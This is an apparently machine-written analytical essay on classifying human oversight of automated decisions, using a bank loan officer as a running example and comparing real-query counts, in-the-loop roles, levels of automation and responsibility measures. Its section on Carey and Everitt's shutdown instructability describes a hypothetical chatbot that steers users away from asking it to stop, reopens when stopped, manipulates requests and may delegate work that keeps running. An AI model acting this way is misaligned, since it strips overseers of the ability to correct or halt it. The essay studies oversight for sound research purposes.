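Fewer questions are enough only if the answers are correct. If the oracle wrongly reports that two programs stop when only one does, the machine waits forever for the second. Gasarch proves that a machine guaranteed to finish even after wrong answers needs as many questions as there are programs, so 1,000 programs need 1,000 questions. No other choice of yes-or-no oracle reduces this number. Loan officers make mistakes, so a bank should be wary of a procedure that asks fewer questions by trusting every answer.

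Whether one more question helps depends on the kind of output. If the output can be any string or number, an extra question always lets a machine compute more, provided that no algorithm can decide the oracle's set A. With n questions, a machine can determine which of n items belong to A, but Gasarch shows that it can never do this for 2ⁿ items. So there is a largest number m of items that n questions can settle. With one more question, the machine can settle m + 1 items by using n questions on the first m and asking about the last one directly.

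If the output is only "yes" or "no", extra questions may add nothing. Gasarch gives the example of some oracles that accept logical combinations of simpler questions. With one question to such an oracle, a machine can decide everything it could with any fixed number of questions, even if later questions depend on earlier answers. Similarly, an officer at the loan desk who can reliably answer "Is the income steady, and do either the savings or the employer's letter support the loan?" may settle with one answer what a colleague would settle with three.

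These theorems do not apply directly to a bank, because they concern sets that no algorithm can decide. An officer handles a finite number of applications, so a program could in principle store all the answers. The limit of 2ⁿ outcomes for n yes-or-no answers applies to any oracle, including an officer. In *Some Connections Between Bounded Query Classes and Nonuniform Complexity*, Amir, Beigel and Gasarch study machines with limited time. Their oracle solves an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. They prove that, for any fixed k, a fast program with k questions to this oracle can do more than one with k − 1, provided that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. Most complexity theorists expect that this hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, does not collapse to a finite number of levels.

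The order of the questions can also matter. In *Query Order*, Hemaspaandra, Hempel and Wechsung consider fast programs that put one question to each of two oracles. Suppose one oracle answers simple NP questions and the other answers questions that combine two of them. A program that asks the simple oracle first can decide exactly what a program can with five NP questions fixed in advance. In the opposite order, it can decide only what a program can with three. The later question counts for more because the program can choose it in light of the earlier answer. By analogy, a bank might do better to consult a junior clerk first and use the answer to choose what to ask an experienced loan officer. Gasarch reports, however, that the order makes no difference if one oracle solves the halting problem and the other solves the halting problem for machines that have the first oracle.

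## Do more questions give the human more control?

Chiodo and colleagues propose that the designs with the most real queries have the greatest potential for human agency, alignment with human values, and safety. They say "potential" because they accept that more involved designs also fail in more complicated ways than simpler ones. In particular, they warn that people can mistake the quantity of interaction for its quality, and that many small exchanges may not change the output enough. There are seven objections to using the number of real queries as a sign of control.

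### The developer draws the tree

Suppose a loan program asks an officer ten yes-or-no questions and ends in one of 1,024 different loans, all with an interest rate of at least 9%. Each answer affects the outcome by ruling out half of the remaining loans. But if the officer thinks 6% would be fair, no combination of answers leads to that rate. A colleague in an endpoint action, with one blank box to fill in, can write "6%".

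An answer can rule out possible outputs but can't add new ones, just as rejecting offers could not remove a surcharge included in all of them.

The paper's model provides a partial reply, because it allows any string of symbols as an answer. A developer can therefore end a long series of questions with an open one and use the officer's answer unchanged. The blank box then lets the officer reach any outcome, while the earlier questions help the officer decide what to write. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a back-and-forth can reduce a vast set of options to a manageable list.

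The developer also words the questions. "Has the applicant failed to explain the missing year?" and "Is there an ordinary explanation for the missing year?" concern the same fact, and a program can use either one by swapping the branches, without changing the tree's structure. But officers may well judge the same case differently depending on which question they are asked.

The order of events also matters. An officer who sees a score of 55 before judging an application is in a different position from one who writes down a judgement first, although both answer one real query. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, list sequence and initiative among the many ways in which arrangements of people and machines vary. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language about human involvement that makes a system look better than it is. They object that talk of a "loop" reduces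 this variety to a single dimension, and counting queries has the same problem.

The model can represent a leading question, because the officer's answer f(q) depends on the question q. But the three classes don't distinguish leading questions from neutral ones. Chiodo and colleagues put poor interfaces in a separate list of failures and advise developers always to consider that list alongside the reductions.

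### Answers without authority

In a variant of this example, a clerk replaces the loan officer and reads handwritten payslips for the program. The program prompts the clerk for the applicant's income one month at a time, from January to December. If each figure narrows the range of loans the applicant can get, the clerk answers twelve real queries. Yet the clerk has no say over who gets a loan, and may not know what the figures are for.

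*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a similar contrast. Computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" both for an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly asks to label examples and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator answers far more questions, but only the manager has any power over a decision. Chiodo and colleagues exclude work on training a system, which rules out the annotator but not the clerk, who takes part in a running system.

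In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the oracle can stand for human judgement, search results or sensor readings, so the mathematics does not require a person. If the bank replaced the clerk with a scanner, the computation tree would stay the same.

Chiodo and colleagues could reply that a person who answers frequent questions sees more of the process and may notice a problem. They also count interventions that nobody asked for as queries. But noticing a problem helps only if the clerk can interrupt and somebody has to act on the interruption. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), names lack of control over the system as a frequent reason why adding a person fails to prevent harm. Its list of assumptions about human oversight includes that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the system.

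An officer who disagrees with a likely refusal may approve the loan, but a clerk may not act on that disagreement by entering €2,900 for a payslip that shows €2,100. The tree includes the false figure because it has a branch for every answer a person could give. A smaller tree could include only the answers that the person's role permits. For a given payslip, the clerk would then have only one answer, and so no real query, while the officer would still have a choice. But an auditor could not draw this smaller tree from the program alone, because it depends on the terms of the job.

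### Possible and likely outputs

The definition of a real query compares sets of outputs and ignores how likely each output is. If a program can offer a million different loans, a question that rules out just one of them is real. A question that nearly settles the matter may not be, as in this program:

```
Do you trust this applicant?
├── yes: Is the applicant on the fraud list?
│        ├── yes: refuse
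│        └── no:  approve
└── no:  Has head office ordered an exception?
         ├── yes: approve
         └── no:  refuse
```

Suppose 1% of applicants are on the fraud list and head office orders an exception for 1%, regardless of whether the officer trusts them. An applicant the officer trusts has a 99% chance of approval, and one the officer distrusts has a 1% chance. But both outputs remain possible after either answer, so the question about trust is not a real query. The only real query on each path is the routine check that follows. The paper's first version, from May 2025, would have counted the question about trust, but only because it also counted idle questions.

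Chiodo and colleagues can defend comparing sets because they care more about safety than average performance. If one of the million outputs would be a disaster, a question that removes it may matter more than all the other questions. A developer who does not know how people will answer also cannot assign probabilities to the branches.

This defence is limited because the paper defines risk as the chance of harm and safety as the reduction of risk. By that definition, a design with more real queries is safer only if it makes harm less likely. The tree does not include likelihoods, which numerical measures of control add.

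### Questions that matter only together

Whether a query is real can also depend on the program's other questions, as in the earlier example of a machine that guesses n = m + k by asking whether m is even and then whether k is even:

| m | k | n |
|---|---|---|
| even | even | even |
| even | odd | odd |
| odd | even | odd |
| odd | odd | even |

Only the second query is real, because the first answer alone excludes no value of n. If the machine asks about k first, only the query about m is real. If n is the sum of twenty integers, only the last of the twenty queries is real, even though changing any single answer would turn n from even to odd. If twenty people answered one query each, the first nineteen would seem to have contributed nothing.

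Chiodo and colleagues reply that a query has substance insofar as it leads to a real one. Read loosely, this would also cover the idle question about visiting a branch, since a real question about the loan follows it. Their discussion of the example suggests a stricter reading, in which the later question must depend on the earlier one to be real. The question about k is no longer real if the machine omits the question about m, but the question about the loan is still real if the bank omits the one about the visit.

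A more direct test compares two officers who would answer every question alike except one. The question matters if the program could give them different outputs for the same application. The question about m passes because changing only that answer changes whether n is even. The question about trust also passes. If two officers both find no entry on the fraud list and no order from head office, but disagree about trust, one gets an approval and the other a refusal. The question about the visit fails, provided that "Should this loan go ahead?" counts as the same question on both branches.

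This test also avoids an awkward consequence of the paper's definition. Under that definition, any program that has N possible outputs and always reaches one of them unless someone stops it has a path with at most N − 1 real queries. At a real query, at least two branches have different sets of possible outputs, so at least one branch rules out an output that was possible before. An officer who takes such a branch at every real query has only one possible output left after at most N − 1 of them, and no later query can be real.

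For a choice between "approve" and "refuse", N is 2, so there is always a path with at most one real query. An involved interaction needs more than one real query on every path, so a program with only these two outputs cannot be one, however long its conversation with the officer. This is a problem for Chiodo and colleagues, who recommend involved interaction for credit decisions. The small program about seasonal income qualifies only because it has a third output, approval of half the amount.

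A bank could add outputs by giving reasons, so that "refused because of low income" and "refused because of unstable work" are different outputs. That is sensible if the applicant can use the reasons. But the bank could also print all the officer's answers at the bottom of the letter. Every question would then count as real, including the one about the visit, and the comparison of two officers would be misleading too. Anyone who applies either test first has to specify which differences between outputs count.

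### When stopping amounts to refusing

Chiodo and colleagues do not count stopping as an output, partly because someone still has to decide on the stopped application. But suppose the program drafts an approval and the officer stops it. If the applicant needs the money by Friday to secure a flat and nobody takes up the case before then, the stop has the same effect for the applicant as a refusal.

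The stop button gives the officer an effective choice over applicants the program would approve, but much less over those it would refuse, because stopping a refusal does not get the applicant any money.

Chiodo and colleagues also classify a self-driving car that Uber was testing in 2018 as trivial monitoring, although the driver could brake or take over the steering. Under their definitions, the driver could end the automated process but could not otherwise change its decisions. Yet braking could greatly change the outcome for a pedestrian in front of the car.

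Baum and Laux also explain why a supervisor who can intervene may be useful without doing so. When decisions take effect by default while a supervisor watches, a supervisor who leaves a decision alone makes no causal difference to it, but has still certified it and would have prevented a faulty one. When a decision needs the supervisor's approval to take effect, Baum and Laux call the approval a "gate" and treat the supervisor as part of the process that produces the decision, even if the approval is routine.

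The scheme needs a convention about stopping so that systems with only an off switch stay in the lowest class, but the convention would be fairer if it depended on what happens after a stop. If another officer promptly takes over the application, there is no output yet, but if the bank closes all stopped applications after 30 days, stopping has the same result as "refuse" and should count as that output. The officer at the first loan desk would then have a real query for applicants with 60 points or more, and none for the rest.

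### An officer's answers fit in a finite table

A loan officer who answered a question every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 220 days a year for 40 years would give about 25 million answers. A program could store them all in a table and look each one up. Every finite table is computable, and if the oracle f is computable, so is everything that is Turing reducible to f. By the usual standards of computability theory, a machine could therefore carry out even the most involved interaction by itself.

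However, nobody has the table when it is needed. Next year's winning lottery numbers also form a finite table that some short program prints, but nobody can use that program to buy the right ticket because nobody yet knows which program it is. Chiodo and colleagues' account depends on this ignorance. The classes describe the design before anyone fills the officer's place, so they do not depend on whether f is computable.

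This preserves the classes but weakens their link to the theorems. The halting problem separates Turing reductions from many-one reductions, but that does not mean a bank's third loan desk can do anything its second cannot. The pattern of questions and answers does carry over, as do results that hold for any oracle.

How well the developer can predict the officer's answers is also a matter of degree. After ten years of rulings, the bank might train a model that predicts the officer correctly 99% of the time. The tree would be the same, but it would be harder to say that the officer does something the developer cannot automate. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that even "What is 1+1?" can be a real query, and suggest that asking people a series of such pointless questions may not meet legal requirements for meaningful input. To exclude such questions, one has to ask why the bank asks a person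 at all.

### A design and what people do with it

The last objection is that the scheme sometimes classifies an arrangement by what its design allows anyone to do and sometimes by what one person does with it. This happens in the SCHUFA case, where Chiodo and colleagues moved the arrangement to a lower class because the banks' decisions amounted to a total function.

This test flags thoughtful officers as well as careless ones when it is applied to behaviour. For any given officer, the bank's procedure amounts to some function Tᶠ from applications to outputs, and the finite table shows that a machine could compute it. The careless officer differs because a rule the bank already has, such as "approve at 60 points or more", predicts every ruling.

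The *design*, T•, determines which outputs a person in the officer's role could produce, while the *realised behaviour*, Tᶠ, is what happens with a particular officer in that role. A bank can change the realised behaviour by retraining the officer or reducing the workload, without changing the program.

Records of past decisions show only part of the realised behaviour. Imagine that two officers each follow the program's score in all 1,000 of their cases. One never opens the files, while the other reads every file and agrees with the score each time. Their records are identical, but they would behave differently if the program mistook parental leave for unemployment. The bank could tell them apart by slipping in some test applications with known errors. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys and workplace observation to find out how often people override or go along with AI systems, and how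 they understand their role.

Baum and Laux similarly distinguish a person's role in a process from their role in a particular outcome. Suppose a supervisor watches a program make 1,000 decisions and changes three of them. The supervisor has the same role in the process throughout, but was necessary only for the three changed results, since the other 997 would have occurred anyway. Baum and Laux add that a person in the right position also needs the ability, information and authority to use it.

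Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction makes it harder for the human to slip back into approving without thought. A bank officer who is asked what information should replace a missing credit history cannot just answer yes or no. But the officer could give the same answer every time, such as "use the regional average". They also concede that a machine might be able to answer all the questions in such a design.

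Its list of failures deals with the problem better. There, Chiodo and colleagues describe the banks' behaviour as a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. On this account, the design was always an endpoint action, and the people in it failed to use the power it gave them. An auditor could record both facts without reclassifying the design.

### Which objections call for repair?

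The definitions should change in response to three of the objections. Comparing two officers deals with questions that matter only in combination, once the auditor has specified which differences between outputs count. A stop should count as an output when it has the same consequences as an output. The class should describe only the design, and a separate account should describe how people use it.

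The other four limit the scheme's scope. A computation tree does not show whether the developer left out a fair option or worded a question to get a certain answer, whether the person has the authority to act on their own judgement, or how likely each output is. Because the table is finite, theorems about unsolvable problems can suggest ways to describe oversight but cannot prove that one bank's design is more powerful than another's. The proposal is most plausible when two designs allow the same outputs and give the same competent person the same authority. Additional real queries then give that person more points at which to affect the result, though whether the results are better depends on how they answer.

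## How do other classifications divide the same designs?

Counting real queries measures what a person's answers can change. Other researchers classify the same arrangements by how much authority the machine has, by whether the process would run without the person, or by what the person knows and intends. A loan officer can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

### Levels of automation

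Engineers ranked ways of dividing work between people and machines long before the current debate about AI. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They use a ten-level scale that goes back to earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At the loan desk, it looks like this:

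- **Level 1:** the officer decides without help.
- **Levels 2 to 4:** the program lists every possible offer (2), narrows the list to a few (3), or recommends one (4).
- **Level 5:** the program carries out its recommendation if the officer approves.
- **Level 6:** the program gives the officer a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
- **Levels 7 to 9:** the program acts by itself and informs the officer always (7), on request (8), or when it chooses to (9).
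- **Level 10:** the program acts by itself and ignores the officer.

The model applies levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. This shows how much of the work before a decision is automated, which the reduction classes don't show. At the second loan desk, the officer makes the choice, but the program has done nearly all of the gathering and analysis, and the officer sees only a summary page.

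At the third loan desk, the officer supplies facts and judgements along the way, but the program makes the final choice, so that function is highly automated. Chiodo and colleagues nevertheless put this design in the class with the most human involvement.

### Gates and switches

Level 6 is only slightly more automated than level 5 on a scale of this kind, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two. Suppose the bank has 200 letters ready on a day when no officer comes to work. At level 5 none go out, because letters need an officer's approval (a "gate"). At level 6 they all go out, because an officer only has a chance to veto them (a "switch").

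Baum and Laux define both roles relative to a decision process P, such as the handling of a loan application:

- A person is **in the loop** if and only if P cannot effectively produce a decision by any route without that person's contribution. This role is *constitutive*.
- A person is **on the loop** if and only if P always produces a decision by default, but the person could intervene to prevent, change or override the decision, or P itself. This role is *corrective*.

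"By default" means nobody outside the process intervenes. "Effectively" means the decision must take effect, so a finished letter that still needs a signature does not count.

The definition of "in the loop", read strictly, fails for a team. If any of three officers may sign a letter, no particular officer is necessary, so none is in the loop individually. To apply the definition, the bank would have to treat the three as one role.

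The definitions also don't cover the mixed design in which the program decides clear cases and refers scores from 50 to 70 to an officer. The officer isn't needed for every decision, but a referred case gets no decision unless the officer makes one. Baum and Laux deal with such systems by dividing them into smaller processes. In their example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The bank could similarly treat the referred applications as a separate process.

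### Before, during and after the decision

A person on the loop can act at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish three:

- **Synchronous:** the person watches the system in real time and can intervene before a decision takes effect.
- **Asynchronous:** the person reviews past decisions, for example in a weekly audit, and can change how the system behaves in future.
- **Anticipatory:** the person sets rules, limits or values before the system operates.

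A review is synchronous if it can catch a mistake before the decision reaches the applicant, however long that takes. If the bank holds all its letters until Friday and the officer reviews them before they are released, the review is still synchronous. Only synchronous intervention can make the person necessary for an individual decision, because an audit comes too late for the decisions it examines and rules set in advance shape many decisions at once.

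Baum and Laux apply the anticipatory label only when a person directs a system already in service, sets the rules for a particular use of it, and can inspect the results and revise the rules. Without these conditions, the label could cover all of software engineering, because every design choice constrains what a system does later. Under them, a lending limit that nobody can revise is part of the design rather than a form of oversight.

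*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves. In its example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so the leader writes a "normative agenda", which states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back. The last part reintroduces real-time intervention, under conditions the leader chose beforehand.

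### Judging with the machine or through it

Two people in the same causal position may still form their judgements differently. Baum and Laux call the relationship between person and machine *complementary* if the person could in principle reach the same judgement by independent means. They call it *hybrid* if the judgement could not have the same content without the machine's way of representing the case, though the difference between the two is a matter of degree.

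A judge who weighs a program's estimate of reoffending against their own knowledge of the case is in the loop with complementary judgement. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display is also in the loop, but with hybrid judgement. Both kinds of judgement occur on the loop too. The supervisor of a warehouse robot fleet may rely on an independent understanding of logistics, while a doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for years may have come to perceive danger in terms of the system's models.

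The doctor's case is troubling for oversight because checking a system requires some independence from it. It also casts doubt on the oracle model's assumption that the person's answers f are fixed. A loan officer who has read the program's scores for ten years may have learned from them what a risky applicant looks like, in which case the machine T has helped to shape f.

### Six designs under both schemes

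The table classifies six versions of the loan desk. In the first two, the officer cannot edit the letter.

| Design | What happens | Reduction scheme | Causal scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sign-off | The program drafts a letter, which goes out only if the officer signs it | Trivial monitoring | In the loop |
| Timed veto | The letter goes out after an hour unless the officer stops it | Trivial monitoring | On the loop, synchronous |
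| Menu choice | The program lists three loans and waits for the officer to pick one | Endpoint action | In the loop |
| Step-by-step dialogue | The program asks several real queries, waits for each answer, and then decides | Involved interaction | In the loop |
| Weekly audit | The officer reads the week's decisions afterwards and may adjust the program | No human query within one decision; possible real queries over several weeks | On the loop, asynchronous |
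| Rules set in advance | The officer sets lending rules and revises them after seeing results | Part of the input to one decision; possible real queries over several revisions | On the loop, anticipatory |

The reduction scheme can classify each of the last two designs in two ways, depending on where the computation begins and ends. If each application is a separate computation, the officer's rules are part of the input, like the destination a driver types into a route planner. If a whole year of lending is one computation, each revision of the rules is a human query, which is real if it changes which series of decisions are still possible. If every path contains more than one real query, the design is an involved interaction, the highest class, even if the officer never sees an application before the program decides it.

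The causal scheme handles these designs more easily because it has a category for each of them. But it does not distinguish how much the human can change. Under this scheme, an auditor who may only adjust the cut-off by one point has the same role as one who may rewrite the entire scoring formula.

### Is a mandatory sign-off in the loop?

The main disagreement is over the first row of the table. Baum and Laux classify an officer whose signature the bank requires as in the loop, however routine signing has become. Chiodo and colleagues classify the same officer's work as trivial monitoring, which they equate with being on the loop.

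Baum and Laux compare the process with and without the officer's contribution. There is no decision without a signature, so the officer is necessary. Chiodo and colleagues instead compare the outputs that the officer's different answers allow. Stops do not count as outputs, so the drafted letter is the only possible output.

Neither comparison determines the result of the other. If the program with the menu of three loans sends the cheapest one when the officer has not chosen within an hour, the officer is no longer necessary and moves from in the loop to on the loop. The query is still real, because the officer can still pick any of the three loans. A sign-off, by contrast, makes the officer necessary but doesn't give them a choice of outputs.

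The causal scheme captures what happens when the person is absent, overloaded or asleep. This matters a great deal for safety, but the reduction scheme puts the sign-off and the timed veto in the same class even though they differ in this respect. In a footnote to the first version of their paper, Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a gatekeeper who must sign off on decisions may have a crucial safety role, but their classes do not reflect it.

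The reduction scheme captures whether the person can correct a mistake. An officer who picks from a menu may be able to grant a loan that the program would wrongly refuse, but one who can only sign or withhold a letter cannot. The causal scheme classes both officers as in the loop. It also classes both an officer who can only stop a letter and one who can rewrite it as on the loop.

A bank could also easily make an employee necessary to an automated process by adding a "continue" button and having the process wait until the employee presses it. Baum and Laux count this employee as in the loop, because they do not treat being in the loop as a safeguard in itself. They define a *human overseer* as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a process and intervene in order to reduce its risks substantially. An employee who clicks "continue" without thinking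 does not meet this definition. Chiodo and colleagues also reject such rubber-stamping, but they try to exclude it through their definitions of the classes, whereas Baum and Laux add a separate standard for oversight, which they also use to interpret European law.

On their account, an overseer, in that role, is outside the process. The same person may also work inside it, but then has to check a process they help to run. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation. In its example, a radiologist who uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans belongs to the "task layer", and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the "oversight layer". The paper further divides the oversight layer into people who correct individual outputs, people who look for patterns across many outputs, and people who enforce laws and contracts. An oracle machine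 can represent all of these people, but the three classes based on how much the human controls do not show who is checking whom, because the function f may combine several people's answers.

An auditor can avoid the dispute over labels by recording what happens in each design if the person does nothing and which results the person can bring about. In the mandatory sign-off design, nothing goes out until the officer approves it, and the officer cannot change it.

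### What an effective overseer needs

A person may have the right position and still be unable to use it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
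- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due.

Causal power is the closest of these to a real query. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. A question whose answer the program discards would also be a pseudo-option. But a working stop button can be enough for causal power, for instance over a factory robot, whereas Chiodo and colleagues would put a person who has only that button in the lowest class.

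How much power the human needs depends on the risk. The officer at the first loan desk has enough to prevent a reckless loan but not enough to correct a wrongful refusal.

The other three conditions cover things that a computation tree leaves out. The clerk who reads payslips for the program may lack epistemic access because they don't know what the figures are for. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the work so dull that their attention inevitably drifts, which Sterz and colleagues treat as a loss of self-control. A racist supervising university admissions could meet the first three conditions and use them to push down highly ranked applicants of colour. More real queries would give this person more chances to do harm.

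The conditions are deliberately vague because what counts as "enough" knowledge or power varies by setting. They are more useful as a list of things to investigate than for classifying designs. Most of them also depend on the person rather than the software, so a bank can meet them with one officer but not with another.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

*Meaningful human control* is a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons. Its supporters hold that people, and not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, found that policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and based one on philosophical work about free will. It has two conditions:

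- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. It would act differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Suppose the bank decides that parental leave must not count against applicants. The program tracks this reason if its treatment of gaps in employment changes to match. The tracing condition requires, among other things, that someone at the bank or its supplier understand that the program may confuse leave with unemployment.

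Neither condition refers to queries or vetoes. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this theory depends mainly on how far a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, and less on a direct causal link between controller and machine. A program could therefore be under meaningful human control without ever consulting anyone, and sending an officer 20 real queries might not be enough to put it under such control.

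A system can also follow small, immediate reasons while missing larger ones. The agent that handles a research leader's correspondence might decline a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full diary. In Baum and colleagues' example, most of these refusals affect students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The leader, who is committed to mentoring, would object to the pattern even though no single refusal looks wrong. Someone who checked the agent's actions one at a time, under either the reduction or the causal scheme, could approve all of them.

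The difficulty is establishing whose reasons count, and which ones. A bank's managers, officers and applicants may all have good reasons that conflict. Researchers have not agreed on a list of conditions either. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found tracing in 17 of the records it analysed and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

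### Control in a causal diagram

All of these approaches leave room for a machine that influences the person who is supposed to control it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include this possibility in a mathematical definition. They use *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show how decisions and events affect one another. Their basic diagram is a chain:

```
system's first action → human's request → system's response
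                      → shutdown or not → value for the human
```

In their example, a chatbot's goal is to keep a user talking. It can shape the conversation so that the user does not ask it to stop, and open a new window if the user does.

Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 that the system has shut down. U is the value of the outcome for the human, where 0 is neutral, and U₀ is the value if the system shuts down. Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

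- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If anything sets the request to "shut down", the system certainly shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** the system ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i], where i is the information the human has. In other words, the human asks it to stop whenever stopping has the higher expected value.
- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does no harm on average, so it cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable.

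The system is therefore beneficial on average. Whenever stopping is better, given what the human knows, the human asks the system to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Good results alone do not establish control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates users into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request, so they get what they wanted. But if the users changed their minds and simply wanted the chatbot to obey them, it would still disobey, and they would be worse off than if it had shut down. A system that is obedient and ensures vigilance would not leave users worse off than shutdown after any such change of mind, as long as the change left them vigilant.

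The definition concerns only a stop button. Chiodo and colleagues assume that the system obeys it, since their machine halts as soon as it reads the stop symbol. Carey and Everitt distinguish a request to shut down from the shutdown itself, because a system might ignore the request or already have delegated its work to other programs that keep running.

Their conditions are hard to apply directly. Vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly valuable to the human. A developer who could write that down could build a system to pursue it, with much less need for instructions. Vigilance must also hold with certainty, which no loan officer could promise. Vigilance also depends on what a particular person notices and requests, so the same system may be under one officer's control but not another's.

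## How can the human's share of control be measured?

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for detecting loss of control over AI from public information, warns that a person can be present in a decision process without controlling it. The paper cites reports that officers in an armed conflict approved an AI targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds.

Real queries are hard to verify because an auditor has to compare all the outputs that could follow one answer with all those that could follow another.

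### No general test for real queries

Chiodo and colleagues call this task difficult. It is impossible for arbitrary programs, as the halting problem shows. Suppose a loan officer types a number n into a loan program, which then runs any given program p for n steps. The loan program refuses the loan if p has stopped by then and approves the loan otherwise.

If p never stops, every number leads to approval, so the query is not real. If p stops after 5,000 steps, 4,999 leads to approval and 5,000 leads to refusal, so the query is real. A procedure that could recognise the real queries in any program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

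Banks have little reason to write such programs, and if the input field takes at most six digits, an auditor could try every number. Two runs can also be enough to prove that a design is more than trivial monitoring. If two sets of answers produce different outputs for the same application, the design has at least one real query, because otherwise both outputs would still be possible after the last answer, when only one can be left. To prove that a design is only trivial monitoring, the auditor has to rule out a different output on every path.

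Chiodo and colleagues describe three ways a design can appear to involve the human more than it does. The program may ask a loan officer pointless questions such as "What is 1+1?", ignore the officer's answers, or invert them, for example by refusing a loan because the officer wanted to grant it.

The definition of a real query excludes only queries whose answers the program ignores. If a program asks the officer a trivial sum, then approves the loan if the officer types "2" and refuses it otherwise, the sum counts as a real query. So does a question whose answer the program inverts, because the answer still changes the outcome. To detect these two tricks, the auditor needs to know what the program could have worked out alone and what the officer wanted, and the computation tree contains neither.

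Even a correct classification does not show how much a particular officer contributes, and several researchers have proposed numbers for this.

### How close was the vote?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how far an outcome was from depending on one person. If a person's action was a cause of the outcome, their degree of responsibility is

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. Psychologists have used this measure in experiments, and it is also known as the pivotality model, because a person whose action decides the outcome is pivotal.

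Suppose five loan officers vote on an application and the majority decides. If they approve it by 3 to 2, each of the three who voted for it could have reversed the result alone, so N = 0 and each has degree 1. After a 4–1 approval, one other supporter would have to switch sides first, which gives 1/2. After a 5–0 approval, two would have to switch, which gives 1/3. Anyone who voted against the loan has degree 0. In Chockler and Halpern's example, an 11–0 election gives each voter 1/6.

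These degrees are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 3 after the 3–2 vote and to 5/3 after the unanimous one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that they lie between 0 and 1 but do not behave like probabilities. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) says that the measure still captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

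Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of *blame*, which is the person's expected degree of responsibility given that knowledge. In a firing squad of ten, where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman who holds it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

The measure separates some loan decisions well. If a loan requires approval from both the program and the officer, and both refuse, each has degree 1/2 because the other's refusal would have been enough to block the loan. But an officer who decides alone has degree 1 for every decision, even if they copy the program's recommendation without reading the file, because a different decision would have changed the result. The formula does not include how the officer reached the decision.

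### The uncertainty that the machine leaves

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that the pivotality measure requires a known outcome and a known set of actions, but a system designer needs an average over future cases. People and machines also use each other's information, unlike voters who decide separately. Douer and Meyer therefore measure how much of the person's behaviour remains unpredictable to someone who knows what the machine did.

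They use *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, once Y is known. If X is the officer's ruling, Y is the machine's output and the ruling settles the outcome, the officer's responsibility is

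H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Douer and Meyer mean *causal* responsibility, the part a person's actions play in producing outcomes, as distinct from blame or legal liability.

Suppose that a bank's program recommends denying 20% of applications. An officer who always follows it scores 0, because the recommendation gives away the ruling. A second officer reverses 5% of the denials and 5% of the approvals, picked at random. This officer's score is about 0.37:

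- share of applications denied: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23
- uncertainty about the ruling: H(X) ≈ 0.778 bits
- uncertainty left once the recommendation is known: H(X|Y) ≈ 0.286 bits
- score: 0.286 / 0.778 ≈ 0.37

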